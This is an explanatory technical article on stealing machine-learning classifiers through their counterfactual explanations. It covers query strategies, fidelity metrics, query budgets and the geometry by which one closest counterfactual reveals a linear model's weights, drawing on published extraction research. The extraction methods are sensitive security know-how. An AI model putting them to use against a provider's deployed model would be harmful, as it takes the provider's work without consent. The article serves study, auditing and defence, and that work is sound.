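# Stealing a model through its counterfactual explanations: query strategies and the fidelity of the copy

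## Model stealing and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have reversed an automated decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Model stealing, or model extraction, means building a copy of someone else's machine-learning model by sending it inputs and learning from the answers. Researchers studied the two subjects separately until Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies of several models on the counterfactuals returned by those models' explanation service. They describe their study as the first of its kind. The problem they exposed is general, because an explanation must be true of the model to be useful, and with enough true statements about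 a model, someone can reconstruct it.

### A loan model behind a service

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a lender's classifier looks at two features of an applicant, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan when

$$4 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} \ge 130.$$

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 scores 70, so the lender refuses. On a graph of income against debt, the rule is a straight line that separates approvals from refusals. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes. This invented rule is much simpler than the models in published experiments. The credit-default network that Aïvodji and colleagues attacked takes 23 attributes of a credit-card user and has a hidden layer of 50 neurons, and its boundary is a bent surface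 that can't be drawn.

The lender keeps its rule on a server, and outsiders see only its inputs and outputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell this arrangement as machine learning as a service, typically charging per query. The model on the server is the target model, and the copy an outsider builds from its outputs is the surrogate. Prices and rate limits restrict how many queries the outsider can make, and this number is the query budget.

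### The nearest input with a different answer

Write $m(x)$ for the label that the target model gives to an input $x$, and $c(x,w)$ for the cost of moving from $x$ to some other input $w$. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, define the counterfactual of $x$ as the cheapest input with a different label:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_{w} \; c(x,w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(w) \neq m(x).$$

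When the cost is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, they call the solution the closest counterfactual. Their strongest guarantees about copying a model assume that the service returns exactly that point.

The same model can have different counterfactual explanations, all of them true, depending on the cost function. The refused applicant above is 60 points short. Under Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual is an income of 49.6 and a debt of 22.8. If the cost is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the closest counterfactual raises income alone, to 55, because a thousand pounds of income is worth four points and a thousand pounds of debt only three. The result changes again if each change is measured relative to how much that feature typically varies in the lender's data. With a typical deviation of 5 for income and 10 for debt, raising income by 15 is a change of 3 units and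 paying off 20 of debt is a change of 2, so the closest counterfactual keeps the income and cuts the debt to 10.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest the last of these measures as a sensible first choice. It divides each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their own median. The measure puts the features on a common scale and tends to produce sparse answers, in which most features stay the same. People can follow a change to one or two features more easily than a dozen tiny adjustments.

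Their own trial was on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, their entrance-exam score and their race. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, and the network predicted a result well below the mean. To bring the prediction up to the mean, a search under plain squared Euclidean distance returned a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and a change of race to white. Under the weighted absolute measure the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose to 33.5, and the race again changed to white. (Before the researchers forced the race variable to take one of its two legitimate values, the search had also come back with fractional and negative races.)

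A provider may restrict the search to actionable features, meaning those a person can alter, because nobody can act on advice to change race. This restriction can change the counterfactual again. If the lender treats income as fixed, the applicant at 40 and 30 gets "reduce your debt to 10" under all three measures. A provider can also return several different counterfactuals and let the person choose. Aïvodji and colleagues used a generator that does this, DiCE, which favors counterfactuals that are close to the query and different from one another. Its counterfactuals can still be of little use as advice. For a 33-year-old woman in US census data whom the model placed in the lower income class, one alternative was a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and one hour less work a week. Another was a white-collar occupation with a capital gain of $99,985 and a capital loss of $4,333.

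Practical generators also tend to relax the definition. Wachter and colleagues look for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $f$ is the model's score, $y'$ the score the person wants and $d$ the distance, and they keep increasing $\lambda$ until the score comes near enough to $y'$. The search can settle in a local minimum, so they restart it from several random points and keep the best result. What comes out is close to the query and gets the desired score, near enough, but nothing guarantees that it is the closest such input. An attacker whose method needs the exact closest point inherits the error.

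Services also differ in which decisions they explain. A one-sided service returns counterfactuals only for unfavourable decisions, such as refused loans. A two-sided service returns them for inputs of either class, so an approved borrower could find out how far their income would have to fall before the lender refused. Dissanayake and Dutta expect one-sided services to be more common, since people who got what they wanted seldom need an explanation, but Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for both positive and negative decisions. Explaining both gives more information to the public and also to anyone copying the model, so *DualCF* (2022), which presents a more query-efficient attack, includes restricting counterfactuals to one direction among its countermeasures.

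### Two reasons to want a copy

How good a copy is depends on its intended use. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) start with a commercial thief who wants to avoid the expense of collecting data and training a model. The thief needs a copy that does the task well, which for a lender means identifying the borrowers who will repay, so the relevant measure is accuracy, or agreement with the truth. Other people need a copy that reproduces the target's decisions, including its mistakes. They measure fidelity, the share of a chosen set of inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label.

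An accurate copy and a faithful copy differ whenever the target model makes mistakes. If a lender's model refuses some heavily indebted people who would have repaid, an accurate copy approves them, while a faithful copy refuses them too. For example, Aïvodji and colleagues set out to copy a network that predicted reoffending correctly in 66.3 percent of test cases from records of offenders in Florida, so a perfectly faithful copy would be wrong about a third of the time.

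Attackers want fidelity when they copy a model to prepare for another attack. They can inspect the surrogate's parameters on their own machine and search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. They then try these examples on the target, and more of them work if the surrogate is more faithful. A faithful surrogate also helps with membership inference, which is working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

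The extreme case is functional equivalence, where the surrogate and target agree on every input. Even this does not reveal the original parameters. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in a network of ReLU neurons (units that output zero for any negative input), multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Queries therefore cannot distinguish the original network from the rescaled one.

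Some people with no hostile purpose also want fidelity. Dissanayake and Dutta imagine applicants who pool their experiences to estimate their chances before formally applying, in settings where an application can have a downside. Applying for a credit card, for example, can lower the applicant's credit score. Outside auditors need a copy that reproduces the target's errors, because one that corrected its discriminatory refusals would be worthless as evidence. In 2023, Yadav and colleagues explored using counterfactuals to audit linear classifiers and decision trees.

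Wachter and colleagues explain that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of it, because a change to some other feature may simply have been smaller. In their law-school example, the final counterfactuals changed race for Black students but not for white students, although they all came from the same network. An auditor with a faithful surrogate can change the race on any record and see whether the label changes, without further queries to the original model. The finding is only as reliable as the surrogate's fidelity on those altered records.

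### What the attacker knows and receives

Papers on model stealing often describe the attacker's access only as "black-box". Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, object that the term covers services that return very different amounts of information, from a bare label, to a label with a counterfactual, to the full gradient of the model's output. They propose stating separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the service returns. In theft through counterfactuals, the attacker usually sees no parameters and receives a label and one or more counterfactuals for each query.

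For every attack, the attacker must know which features the service takes as input and what values they can have. Dissanayake and Dutta assume that the attacker knows the range of each feature and can therefore rescale all inputs to between 0 and 1.

A much stronger assumption is that the attacker knows the data distribution, meaning which combinations of features occur among real applicants and how often. Aïvodji and colleagues tested three versions of this assumption. In the version most favourable to the attacker, queries come from a reserved sixth of the dataset that supplied the target's training data. In the next, the attacker knows how each feature varies on its own but not how the features vary together, so a query might describe a teenager with a doctorate. In the least favourable, the attacker samples uniformly from the whole input space, and some queries describe people who could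 not exist. The first version may be realistic for a rival lender, whose own loan book could be close to the right data. Jagielski and colleagues defend a similar assumption, arguing that an attacker usually has unlabelled data already and wants the target's labels for it. For an outsider with no connection to lending, the other two versions seem more realistic.

The attacker may not know the target's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. To simulate this, Aïvodji and colleagues had the attacker train several candidate architectures on the same answers and keep the most faithful surrogate. The training and selection happen offline, so an attacker who doesn't know the architecture needs more computing time but no more queries.

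Two attacks with the same nominal budget can collect quite different amounts of data. Aïvodji and colleagues send each input to both a prediction interface and an explanation interface but count it once. A budget of 1,000 therefore yields at least 2,000 labelled points, the inputs plus their counterfactuals, and a provider that billed the two interfaces separately would charge for 2,000 calls. A one-sided lender, which explains only its rejections, would return 300 counterfactuals for the same 1,000 inputs if it approved 70 percent of them.

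### Why providers return counterfactuals at all

Wachter and colleagues made the case for giving people counterfactuals in a 2017 article, which is also the source of the £30,000 loan example. They start with the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or get a better one next time. None of these aims requires explaining the model's internal workings, which in a modern network can involve millions of interdependent variables. A counterfactual explains a decision without opening the black box, in the sense that it reports how the outcome depended on facts about the person. Wachter and colleagues also argue that counterfactuals are less likely than other disclosures to infringe trade secrets, since the provider need not reveal detailed information about the algorithm.

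This argument seems right for one applicant with one explanation, but model stealing depends on what many explanations disclose together. Two of the more generous parts of the proposal, explanations for favourable decisions and several diverse counterfactuals for each decision, also increase how much someone can collect by querying the model repeatedly.

The law requires explanations, though less specifically than people sometimes think. Aïvodji and colleagues write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation explicitly requires an explanation of the rationale behind significant automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues, writing before the Regulation began to apply in May 2018, argued that it created no such binding right. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require "meaningful information about the logic involved",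 which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general account of the system.

The EU's Court of Justice has since read the Regulation more generously, holding in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that Article 15 entitles people to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula alone is not enough, but the Court thought it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. The AI Act of 2024 adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and its rules on such systems take effect in stages. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. A lender can satisfy it with "insufficient income" and need not say how much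 income would have been enough. Neither legal system requires explanations to be counterfactuals, so a provider has some room to decide how much each answer reveals.

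## Measuring how well the copy matches the target

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity on a finite list of inputs, the reference set. For a target $m$, a surrogate $\tilde m$ and a reference set $D$, Dissanayake and Dutta define it as

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{m,D}(\tilde m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[m(x) = \tilde m(x)\right],$$

where $m(x)$ and $\tilde m(x)$ are the two models' labels for $x$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. *DualCF* uses the same formula under the name "agreement". Accuracy has the same form, with the true outcome in place of $m(x)$. In practice the two need different data. Anyone who can query the target can compute fidelity, but accuracy requires knowing what really happened, and a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

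### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues rank the goals of extraction by difficulty. Queries cannot recover the original weights of many networks, so the hardest realistic goal is functional equivalence, $\tilde m(x) = m(x)$ for every $x$. Fidelity extraction requires only that the copy agree with the target with high probability when $x$ is drawn from a chosen distribution. Task accuracy is the easiest goal because the copy doesn't have to reproduce the target's mistakes.

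Their definition of fidelity allows any measure of similarity between two outputs, but they use only label agreement, as does most work on counterfactuals. Label agreement ignores confidence. If the target gives an applicant a 51 percent chance of repaying and the surrogate gives 99 percent, both labels are "approve" and the pair counts as a full match.

The example of the lender from the previous section shows how far the scores can diverge. The lender approves an applicant when 4 × income − 3 × debt is at least 130, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. Suppose the reference set has five applicants and we know which of them would repay.

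| Income, debt | Would repay | Target | Copy A: 8 × income − 6 × debt ≥ 260 | Copy B: debt under 15 | Copy C: income at least 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 10 | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 50, 30 | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 45, 10 | yes | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| 40, 5 | no | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| 30, 20 | no | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
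| **Accuracy** | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| **Fidelity** | | | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| **Functionally equivalent** | | | yes | no | no |

Copy C makes the best lending decisions but matches the target least closely. Copies A and B have the same fidelity, but A is the target's rule multiplied by two, while B ignores income. An applicant with an income of 20 and no debt would show that B differs from the target, because the target refuses that applicant and B approves them.

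Accuracy and fidelity also differ in real results. One of Aïvodji and colleagues' copies of the reoffending model had a fidelity of 92.9 percent and an accuracy of 67.0 percent, against 66.3 percent for the target. With only two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, so the copy corrected the target in about 3.9 percent of cases and introduced new errors in about 3.2 percent. Comparing only their accuracy would hide the fact that the models disagree on one defendant in fourteen.

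No reference set can establish functional equivalence. Comparing coefficients shows whether two linear rules are equivalent, but Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing two neural networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, even with access to both sets of weights. They also construct small networks that output zero on almost every input. With 256 possible values per feature, such a network with nine hidden neurons can have a non-zero output on only one input in 16.8 million. A copy that always outputs zero would almost certainly score 100 percent on a random sample of a thousand inputs.

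### The reference set decides the number

Dissanayake and Dutta evaluate each surrogate twice, once on held-out records from the original dataset and once on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. In one experiment, the target used US census data (the Adult Income dataset) to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the attacker made 400 queries. When the surrogates were trained in the ordinary way, which treats counterfactuals like any other labelled points, their average fidelity was 91 percent on the held-out records and 84 percent on the uniform inputs.

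The likely reason is that the attacker's queries also came from the census data, so the surrogate had trained on people much like those in the held-out records. A uniform draw picks each feature independently and gives every value the same chance. Most people in the census report no capital gain, for example, but the average gain in a uniform sample is half the maximum. The surrogate learned little from its training data about how to classify such people. On the credit-default data, however, the order reversed, with 89 percent on held-out records and 95 percent on uniform inputs. This could happen if much of the input space lies far from the boundary, where even a rough copy gets the label right.

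Jagielski and colleagues found much larger differences with images. They trained copies on a target's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using the target's own training images and settings. The copies reached 93.4 percent agreement on test images, 67.1 percent on adversarial examples and 60.2 percent on images of random pixels. Training is partly random because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. Even when the researchers fixed both, leaving only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic, agreement was just 93.7, 73.6 and 65.7 percent.

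Later work sometimes cites the first of these results as an upper limit on fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), for instance, gives 93.4 percent as the maximum for a copy made with complete access to the training data and hyperparameters. That limit applies only to one kind of network on one dataset and one reference set. Aïvodji and colleagues' copies of their credit-default model exceeded 98 percent fidelity with far less access.

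The right reference set depends on what the copy is for. A rival lender cares about ordinary applicants, so it should use held-out records. For adversarial examples, or an audit that changes the race on each record, the reference set should consist of the altered inputs, because high fidelity on the original records is weak evidence of high fidelity on the altered ones. Uniformly sampled inputs resemble few real people, but they are useful in theory because expected fidelity is then the share of the input space's volume on which the two models agree, a geometric quantity that mathematicians can bound.

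### Why a constant model can score well

Suppose a lender refuses 90 percent of applicants. A model that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 90 percent on a representative sample, even though building it takes no queries.

Lopsided data is common. *Give Me Some Credit*, a dataset used in the *DualCF* experiments, has 139,974 borrowers labelled "good" and 10,026 labelled "bad", so always answering "good" would be correct for 93.3 percent of them. The *DualCF* researchers kept only as many good records as bad ones, which lowers the accuracy of always answering "good" to 50 percent. Dissanayake and Dutta balanced the census and credit-default data in the same way. Aïvodji and colleagues' label-only baseline for credit default may always predict "no default", since its accuracy of 77.9 percent equals the share of clients who did not default. Its fidelity was still 88.5 percent.

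Balancing makes scores easier to interpret, but it changes the population. A lender's real applicants are not half good and half bad, so fidelity measured on a balanced set may not carry over to them. An alternative is to keep the real proportions and report agreement separately for each class. Suppose the target refuses 900 of 1,000 applicants and approves 100, and the copy gets 25 in each group wrong. The copy's fidelity is 95 percent, only five points above the constant model, which refuses everyone. But the copy agrees with the target on 97 percent of refusals and 75 percent of approvals, while the constant model agrees on 100 percent of refusals and no approvals.

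Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, compresses this into one number:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the fidelity, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two models assigned labels independently, each in its actual proportions. The copy and the target each refuse 90 percent of applicants, so $p_e = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and $\kappa = 0.13/0.18 \approx 0.72$. The constant model has $p_e = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0$. If both models approved half of all applicants, a fidelity of 95 percent would give a kappa of 0.9.

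Kappa does not remove the agreement that arises because two models have learned the same task. Jagielski and colleagues advise reading their 93.4 percent in light of the networks' accuracy, about 90 percent. Two networks that are each right about 90 percent of the images must agree on at least 80 percent of them, even if neither copied the other. The cleanest control is a model trained on true labels without any queries. They ran one in a larger experiment, where the target had learned from a billion Instagram images and the attacker had the public ImageNet collection. Counting the five top-ranked classes out of 1,000, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels had a fidelity of 95.1 percent. Training the same architecture on the target's answers to about 1.3 million queries raised this to 96.2 percent, so most of the agreement did not depend on querying the target.

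All of these scores can still miss an error near the boundary. Suppose a copy of the lender's rule requires 140 points instead of 130. On the graph of income against debt, its boundary is parallel to the target's and two units away, so the models disagree only about applicants in the strip between them. If 3 percent of applicants fall there, fidelity is 97 percent. But among applicants within two units of the target's boundary, agreement is only 50 percent if they are spread evenly on both sides, no better than random guessing. A small change matters most for these applicants, so someone using the copy to estimate their chances would most want it to be accurate here.

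To measure agreement near the boundary, an evaluator can select reference inputs whose closest counterfactual is within a stated distance. Selecting by the target's score is less reliable. *DualCF* explains that neural networks tend to become overconfident in training, so the score can climb from 50 to above 90 percent within a very short distance. The inputs should also be new, because a surrogate will usually do well on the counterfactuals it trained on.

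### Sampling error and variation between attacks

A reference set is a sample, so the measured fidelity $\hat p$ comes with an error. For $n$ independently drawn inputs, an approximate 95 percent interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

A fidelity of 95 percent on 1,000 inputs is therefore uncertain by about 1.4 points either way. The *DualCF* experiments include the Boston Housing data, which has only 506 records, a quarter of them for evaluation. A fidelity of 95 percent on that quarter would be uncertain by almost four points. Breaking agreement down by class also widens the interval. The 75 percent agreement on 100 approvals in the example above is uncertain by 8.5 points.

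The formula is unreliable when agreement is near 100 percent. If two models agree on all 1,000 inputs, it gives an interval of zero width, though a disagreement rate of up to about 0.3 percent would be compatible with the result.

Fidelity also varies between attacks. A second attacker with the same budget would choose different queries, start training from different weights, and end up with a different surrogate. Dissanayake and Dutta report 91 ± 3.2 percent for the census experiment, over 100 runs. If the 3.2 is a standard deviation and the runs are roughly normally distributed, about a third of attackers would get a result below 88 or above 94. Some of the spread comes from the targets, since the researchers trained a new one for each run. The average is certain to within about 0.6 points, so the gap between 91 percent on held-out records and 84 percent on uniform inputs is not noise.

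Aïvodji and colleagues averaged ten runs but didn't report the spread, which makes small differences in their results hard to interpret. Repeating an attack also doesn't reduce the sampling error from using a fixed test set, which is around 1.5 percentage points for their reoffending data, with about 1,190 test records.

### Counting the calls

"400 queries" can mean 400 starting inputs, 400 requests to the service, or 400 billed items. Dissanayake and Dutta's procedure requests the label of each input and, if the label is a refusal, makes another call for the counterfactual. If half of the inputs are labelled as refusals, 400 queries in their sense require 600 calls.

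The table below gives the cost of 100 starting inputs under several strategies, assuming the target refuses half of them. A service might charge separately for labels and explanations, or return both in one response. The attacker doesn't have to pay for the counterfactual's label, since with two classes it must be the opposite of the query's label.

| What the attacker collects | Calls, labels and explanations separate | Calls, both in one response | Labelled points |
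|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Labels and one-sided counterfactuals | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Labels and two-sided counterfactuals | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Labels and a set of five counterfactuals per input | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Labels, counterfactuals, and the counterfactual of each counterfactual | 300 | 200 | 300 |

A provider could also charge for each counterfactual in a set, which would raise the cost of the fourth strategy from 200 units to 600. The last strategy is a variant of *DualCF* that keeps the starting inputs for training. It differs from the others in timing as well as price, because the attacker must wait for the first counterfactual before asking for the second. An attacker using Aïvodji and colleagues' method can send all the queries in one batch.

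Whether queries are counted by starting inputs or by calls can change which method looks better. Dissanayake and Dutta compared this variant with ordinary training on two-sided counterfactuals, using home-equity loan data. With 100 starting inputs each and a surrogate of the target's architecture, the variant reached a test fidelity of 97 percent and ordinary training 94. But if the service returns labels and explanations together, the variant has made 200 calls and ordinary training 100. With 200 calls, ordinary training reached 96 percent. When the surrogate had a different architecture from the target, ordinary training reached 95 percent and the variant 91, at 200 calls each. On credit-default data, the variant stayed ahead at equal calls, by three points with the same architecture and by two with a different one.

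Published query budgets also leave out the queries needed for evaluation. Researchers own the target, so they can label a test set without using up their budget, but an attacker who wants to know the surrogate's fidelity to within 1.4 points needs about 1,000 more labels. In the census experiment, getting those labels would take more calls than the attack itself.

A pair of numbers, such as "91 percent with 400 queries", also doesn't show how quickly a method learns. Jagielski and colleagues compared two ways of copying an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One trained only on images that the target had labelled, while the other, MixMatch, also used the attacker's unlabelled images.

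| Fidelity after | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

MixMatch's lead over the simpler method is 35 points, 17 points or less than 7, depending on the number of queries, so a researcher could make the difference look large or small by reporting only one column. MixMatch also did better with 250 queries than the simpler method did with 4,000, so an attacker using it needs only one-sixteenth as many queries. In the *DualCF* experiments, the gap between attacks that use counterfactuals and attacks that use only labels also narrows, and with enough queries all of them produce a good surrogate. A provider can use a curve of fidelity against number of queries, with the spread between runs marked at each point, to see what a given rate limit would prevent.

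## What one counterfactual reveals that a label does not

A linear model with $p$ features answers "yes" to an input $x$ when $a^\top x \ge b$ and "no" otherwise, where $a$ is a list of $p$ weights and $b$ is a threshold. An attacker who sends $x$ and gets a "no" learns that $a^\top x < b$, which is one inequality on the unknown $a$ and $b$, and infinitely many models satisfy it. A counterfactual for the same input gives equations instead, and how many it gives depends mainly on how the service measures distance.

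Linear models are a realistic target. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear predictors, because regulators want explainable decisions. Logistic regression also counts as linear here, because it compares an increasing function of $a^\top x$ with a cutoff, which is the same as comparing $a^\top x$ itself with a different cutoff.

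### A point, a ball and a direction

Let $w$ be the closest counterfactual of $x$, at distance $r$. The point $w$ lies on the decision boundary, because otherwise the search could have stopped earlier. For a linear model this gives the equation $a^\top w = b$. (Strictly, the "no" region does not contain its own edge, so it may have no closest point. Otto and colleagues treat the edge as part of both regions, as most software in effect does.)

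The closest counterfactual $w$ also shows that every input closer to $x$ than $w$ is has the same label as $x$. If any of them had the other label, the service would have returned that one instead. The decision is therefore known throughout a ball of radius $r$ around $x$, whereas a label gives it only at $x$. This holds for any model, linear or not. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc under Euclidean distance, a diamond if distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and a square if distance is the largest single change.

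Under Euclidean distance, the counterfactual also reveals a third fact, that the line from $x$ to $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. This is the most useful of the three for copying the model. Yadav and colleagues showed this perpendicularity for linear models in 2023, and Dissanayake and Dutta extended it to any differentiable boundary.

To see why, imagine inflating a ball around $x$ until it first touches the boundary. It touches at $w$, and no part of the boundary is inside it. Now suppose that the line from $w$ to $x$ were not perpendicular to the boundary's tangent plane at $w$. Then some direction $t$ in that plane would lean towards $x$, meaning that $(x-w)^\top t > 0$. Take a small step of length $s$ along the boundary in this direction. A smooth boundary stays very close to its tangent plane near $w$, so the step ends at a point $w_s = w + s\,t + e$, where the error $e$ shrinks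 faster than $s$. The squared distance from $x$ to this new point is

$$\lVert x - w_s \rVert^2 = r^2 - 2s\,(x-w)^\top t + (\text{terms that shrink faster than } s),$$

which is less than $r^2$ once $s$ is small enough. That would put a piece of the boundary inside the ball, where there isn't any. So $(x-w)^\top t = 0$ for every direction $t$ in the tangent plane, and the line is perpendicular.

For example, the lender from the earlier sections approves when 4 × income − 3 × debt is at least 130. The closest counterfactual for the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 had an income of 49.6 and a debt of 22.8. The changes of +9.6 and −7.2 are in the ratio 4 to −3, the same ratio as the secret weights.

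The proof needs a boundary that is smooth at $w$ and a search that can move freely. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Where a crease juts out towards the query, the closest counterfactual can lie on the crease, which has no single tangent plane, and many different queries then get the same counterfactual. The proof can also fail when a feature has a limited range. If the shortest path to the boundary would take an applicant's debt below zero, the search has to stop at zero, and the line from $x$ to $w$ need not be perpendicular to the boundary. For a smooth curved boundary, the tangent plane matches the boundary exactly at $w$ but only approximates it further away.

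### Finding the same things with labels alone

An attacker who gets only labels can still find boundary points by repeated halving. The boundary must cross the segment between two inputs with different labels. The attacker asks for the label of the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten halvings leave 1/1,024 of the segment, which locates the crossing to within 0.001 if the segment has length 1.

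Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a method for recovering all the weights of a linear classifier. Their example is a spammer who wants the smallest change to an email that gets it past a filter. This change is in effect a counterfactual that the filter doesn't provide. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time. The feature whose change flips the label must have a non-zero weight. Since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision, the spammer can set the size of this weight to 1.

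The attacker next runs a binary search along that feature until the input is right beside the boundary, then moves it one unit away. From there, the attacker searches along each of the other features separately. If feature $i$ has to move by $t_i$ to flip the label, its weight has size $1/t_i$, because $t_i$ times that size must equal one unit.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when $2x_1 - x_2 \ge 3$. Scaled so that the first weight is 1, the rule becomes $x_1 - 0.5x_2 \ge 1.5$. The boundary crosses the first axis at (1.5, 0), so the attacker moves back to (0.5, 0), where the answer is "no". Lowering $x_2$ from there changes the answer to "yes" at $x_2 = -2$. A change of 2 in $x_2$ offsets a change of 1 in $x_1$, so the second weight has size 1/2. It is negative because lowering $x_2$ produced the "yes".

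With 20 features, the attacker makes about 20 searches of about ten labels each, or roughly 200 labels in total. Finding the first feature can take up to 20 more labels, and working out how far to look in each direction can take up to another 20. The attacker can halve the error by using one more label per feature.

No label-only method could need much fewer than 200 labels, because each "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit of information, and 20 numbers known to ten binary digits each amount to 200 bits. A counterfactual for the same model is also a list of 20 numbers, so at the same precision it can carry as much information as 200 labels. A linear model has $p$ weights and a threshold, but their common scale doesn't affect its decisions, so $p$ numbers are enough to describe the model, and one counterfactual has $p$ coordinates.

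Lowd and Meek's method works only for continuous features. They prove that if every feature is Boolean (true or false), even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. Their construction gives one feature a tiny weight and all the others whole-number weights. The tiny weight matters only if some subset of the others adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a subset is a hard problem. Boolean features also make counterfactuals less precise, because flipping one usually jumps over the boundary, so the counterfactual doesn't give an exact equation.

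In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) recovered the 935,370 parameters of an image classifier from its labels alone. The classifier had 832 hidden neurons in four layers. Their attack finds a point on the decision boundary and follows the flat piece around it until the boundary bends. Each bend is where a hidden neuron switches on or off, and with enough bends the attacker can solve for the neurons' weights, layer by layer. Both the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the size of the network. An earlier attack by Chen and colleagues needed exponential time, and they had tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons. On the 832-neuron network, it would have taken about $2^{256}$ steps.

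*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) challenges the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. It examines neurons that are almost always switched on. Such a neuron rarely bends the boundary, but the attack needs its weights to proceed accurately, and finding an input at which it switches gets exponentially harder as networks get deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the slowest computation, which sorts the bends by the neuron that caused them, and reports that this accelerates extraction by several orders of magnitude.

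These label-only attacks can already copy some networks, but counterfactuals let an attacker do it with fewer queries. One closest counterfactual gives both a point on the boundary and the direction perpendicular to the boundary there. With labels alone, finding the point takes about ten queries, and finding the direction takes about ten more for each remaining feature. The label-only attacks also require an attacker who can submit any artificial input, whereas real applicants who pool their letters from a bank can use only what the bank sent them.

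### One counterfactual can be enough for a linear model

Send the input (3, 0) to the model with the boundary $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$. Since $2 \times 3 - 0 = 6$, the answer is "yes". Under Euclidean distance the closest counterfactual is (1.8, 0.6), so the change is (−1.2, 0.6). The boundary is perpendicular to this change and passes through (1.8, 0.6), which gives

$$-1.2\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 = -1.2 \times 1.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = -1.8.$$

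Dividing by −0.6 gives $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$. The attacker now has the exact line from one answer and can use the label of (3, 0) to determine which side is "yes". On a one-sided service, they don't need to ask for the label, because only a refused applicant gets a counterfactual.

Otto and colleagues prove that this works for every distance based on a differentiable norm, meaning one whose balls have no corners or edges. If $f$ is the norm, then the gradient of $f$ at $w - x$ gives the weights up to scale, and $w$ gives the threshold. They assume that the attacker can query any point in $p$-dimensional space, that the service returns the exact optimum, and that every feature is free to change. The query must also lie off the boundary, as a randomly chosen point does with probability one.

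To compute that gradient, the attacker must know which distance the service uses, and services often rescale the features before measuring it. Suppose the lender uses Euclidean distance after dividing income by 5 and debt by 10, their typical deviations. The applicant at (40, 30) then gets the counterfactual (44.6, 16.2), a change of +4.6 in income and −13.8 in debt. An attacker who assumed this change was perpendicular to the decision boundary would conclude that debt counts three times as much as income. An attacker who knows the scaling divides the changes by 25 and 100, the squares of the deviations, and gets the correct ratio of income to debt weights, 4 to −3.

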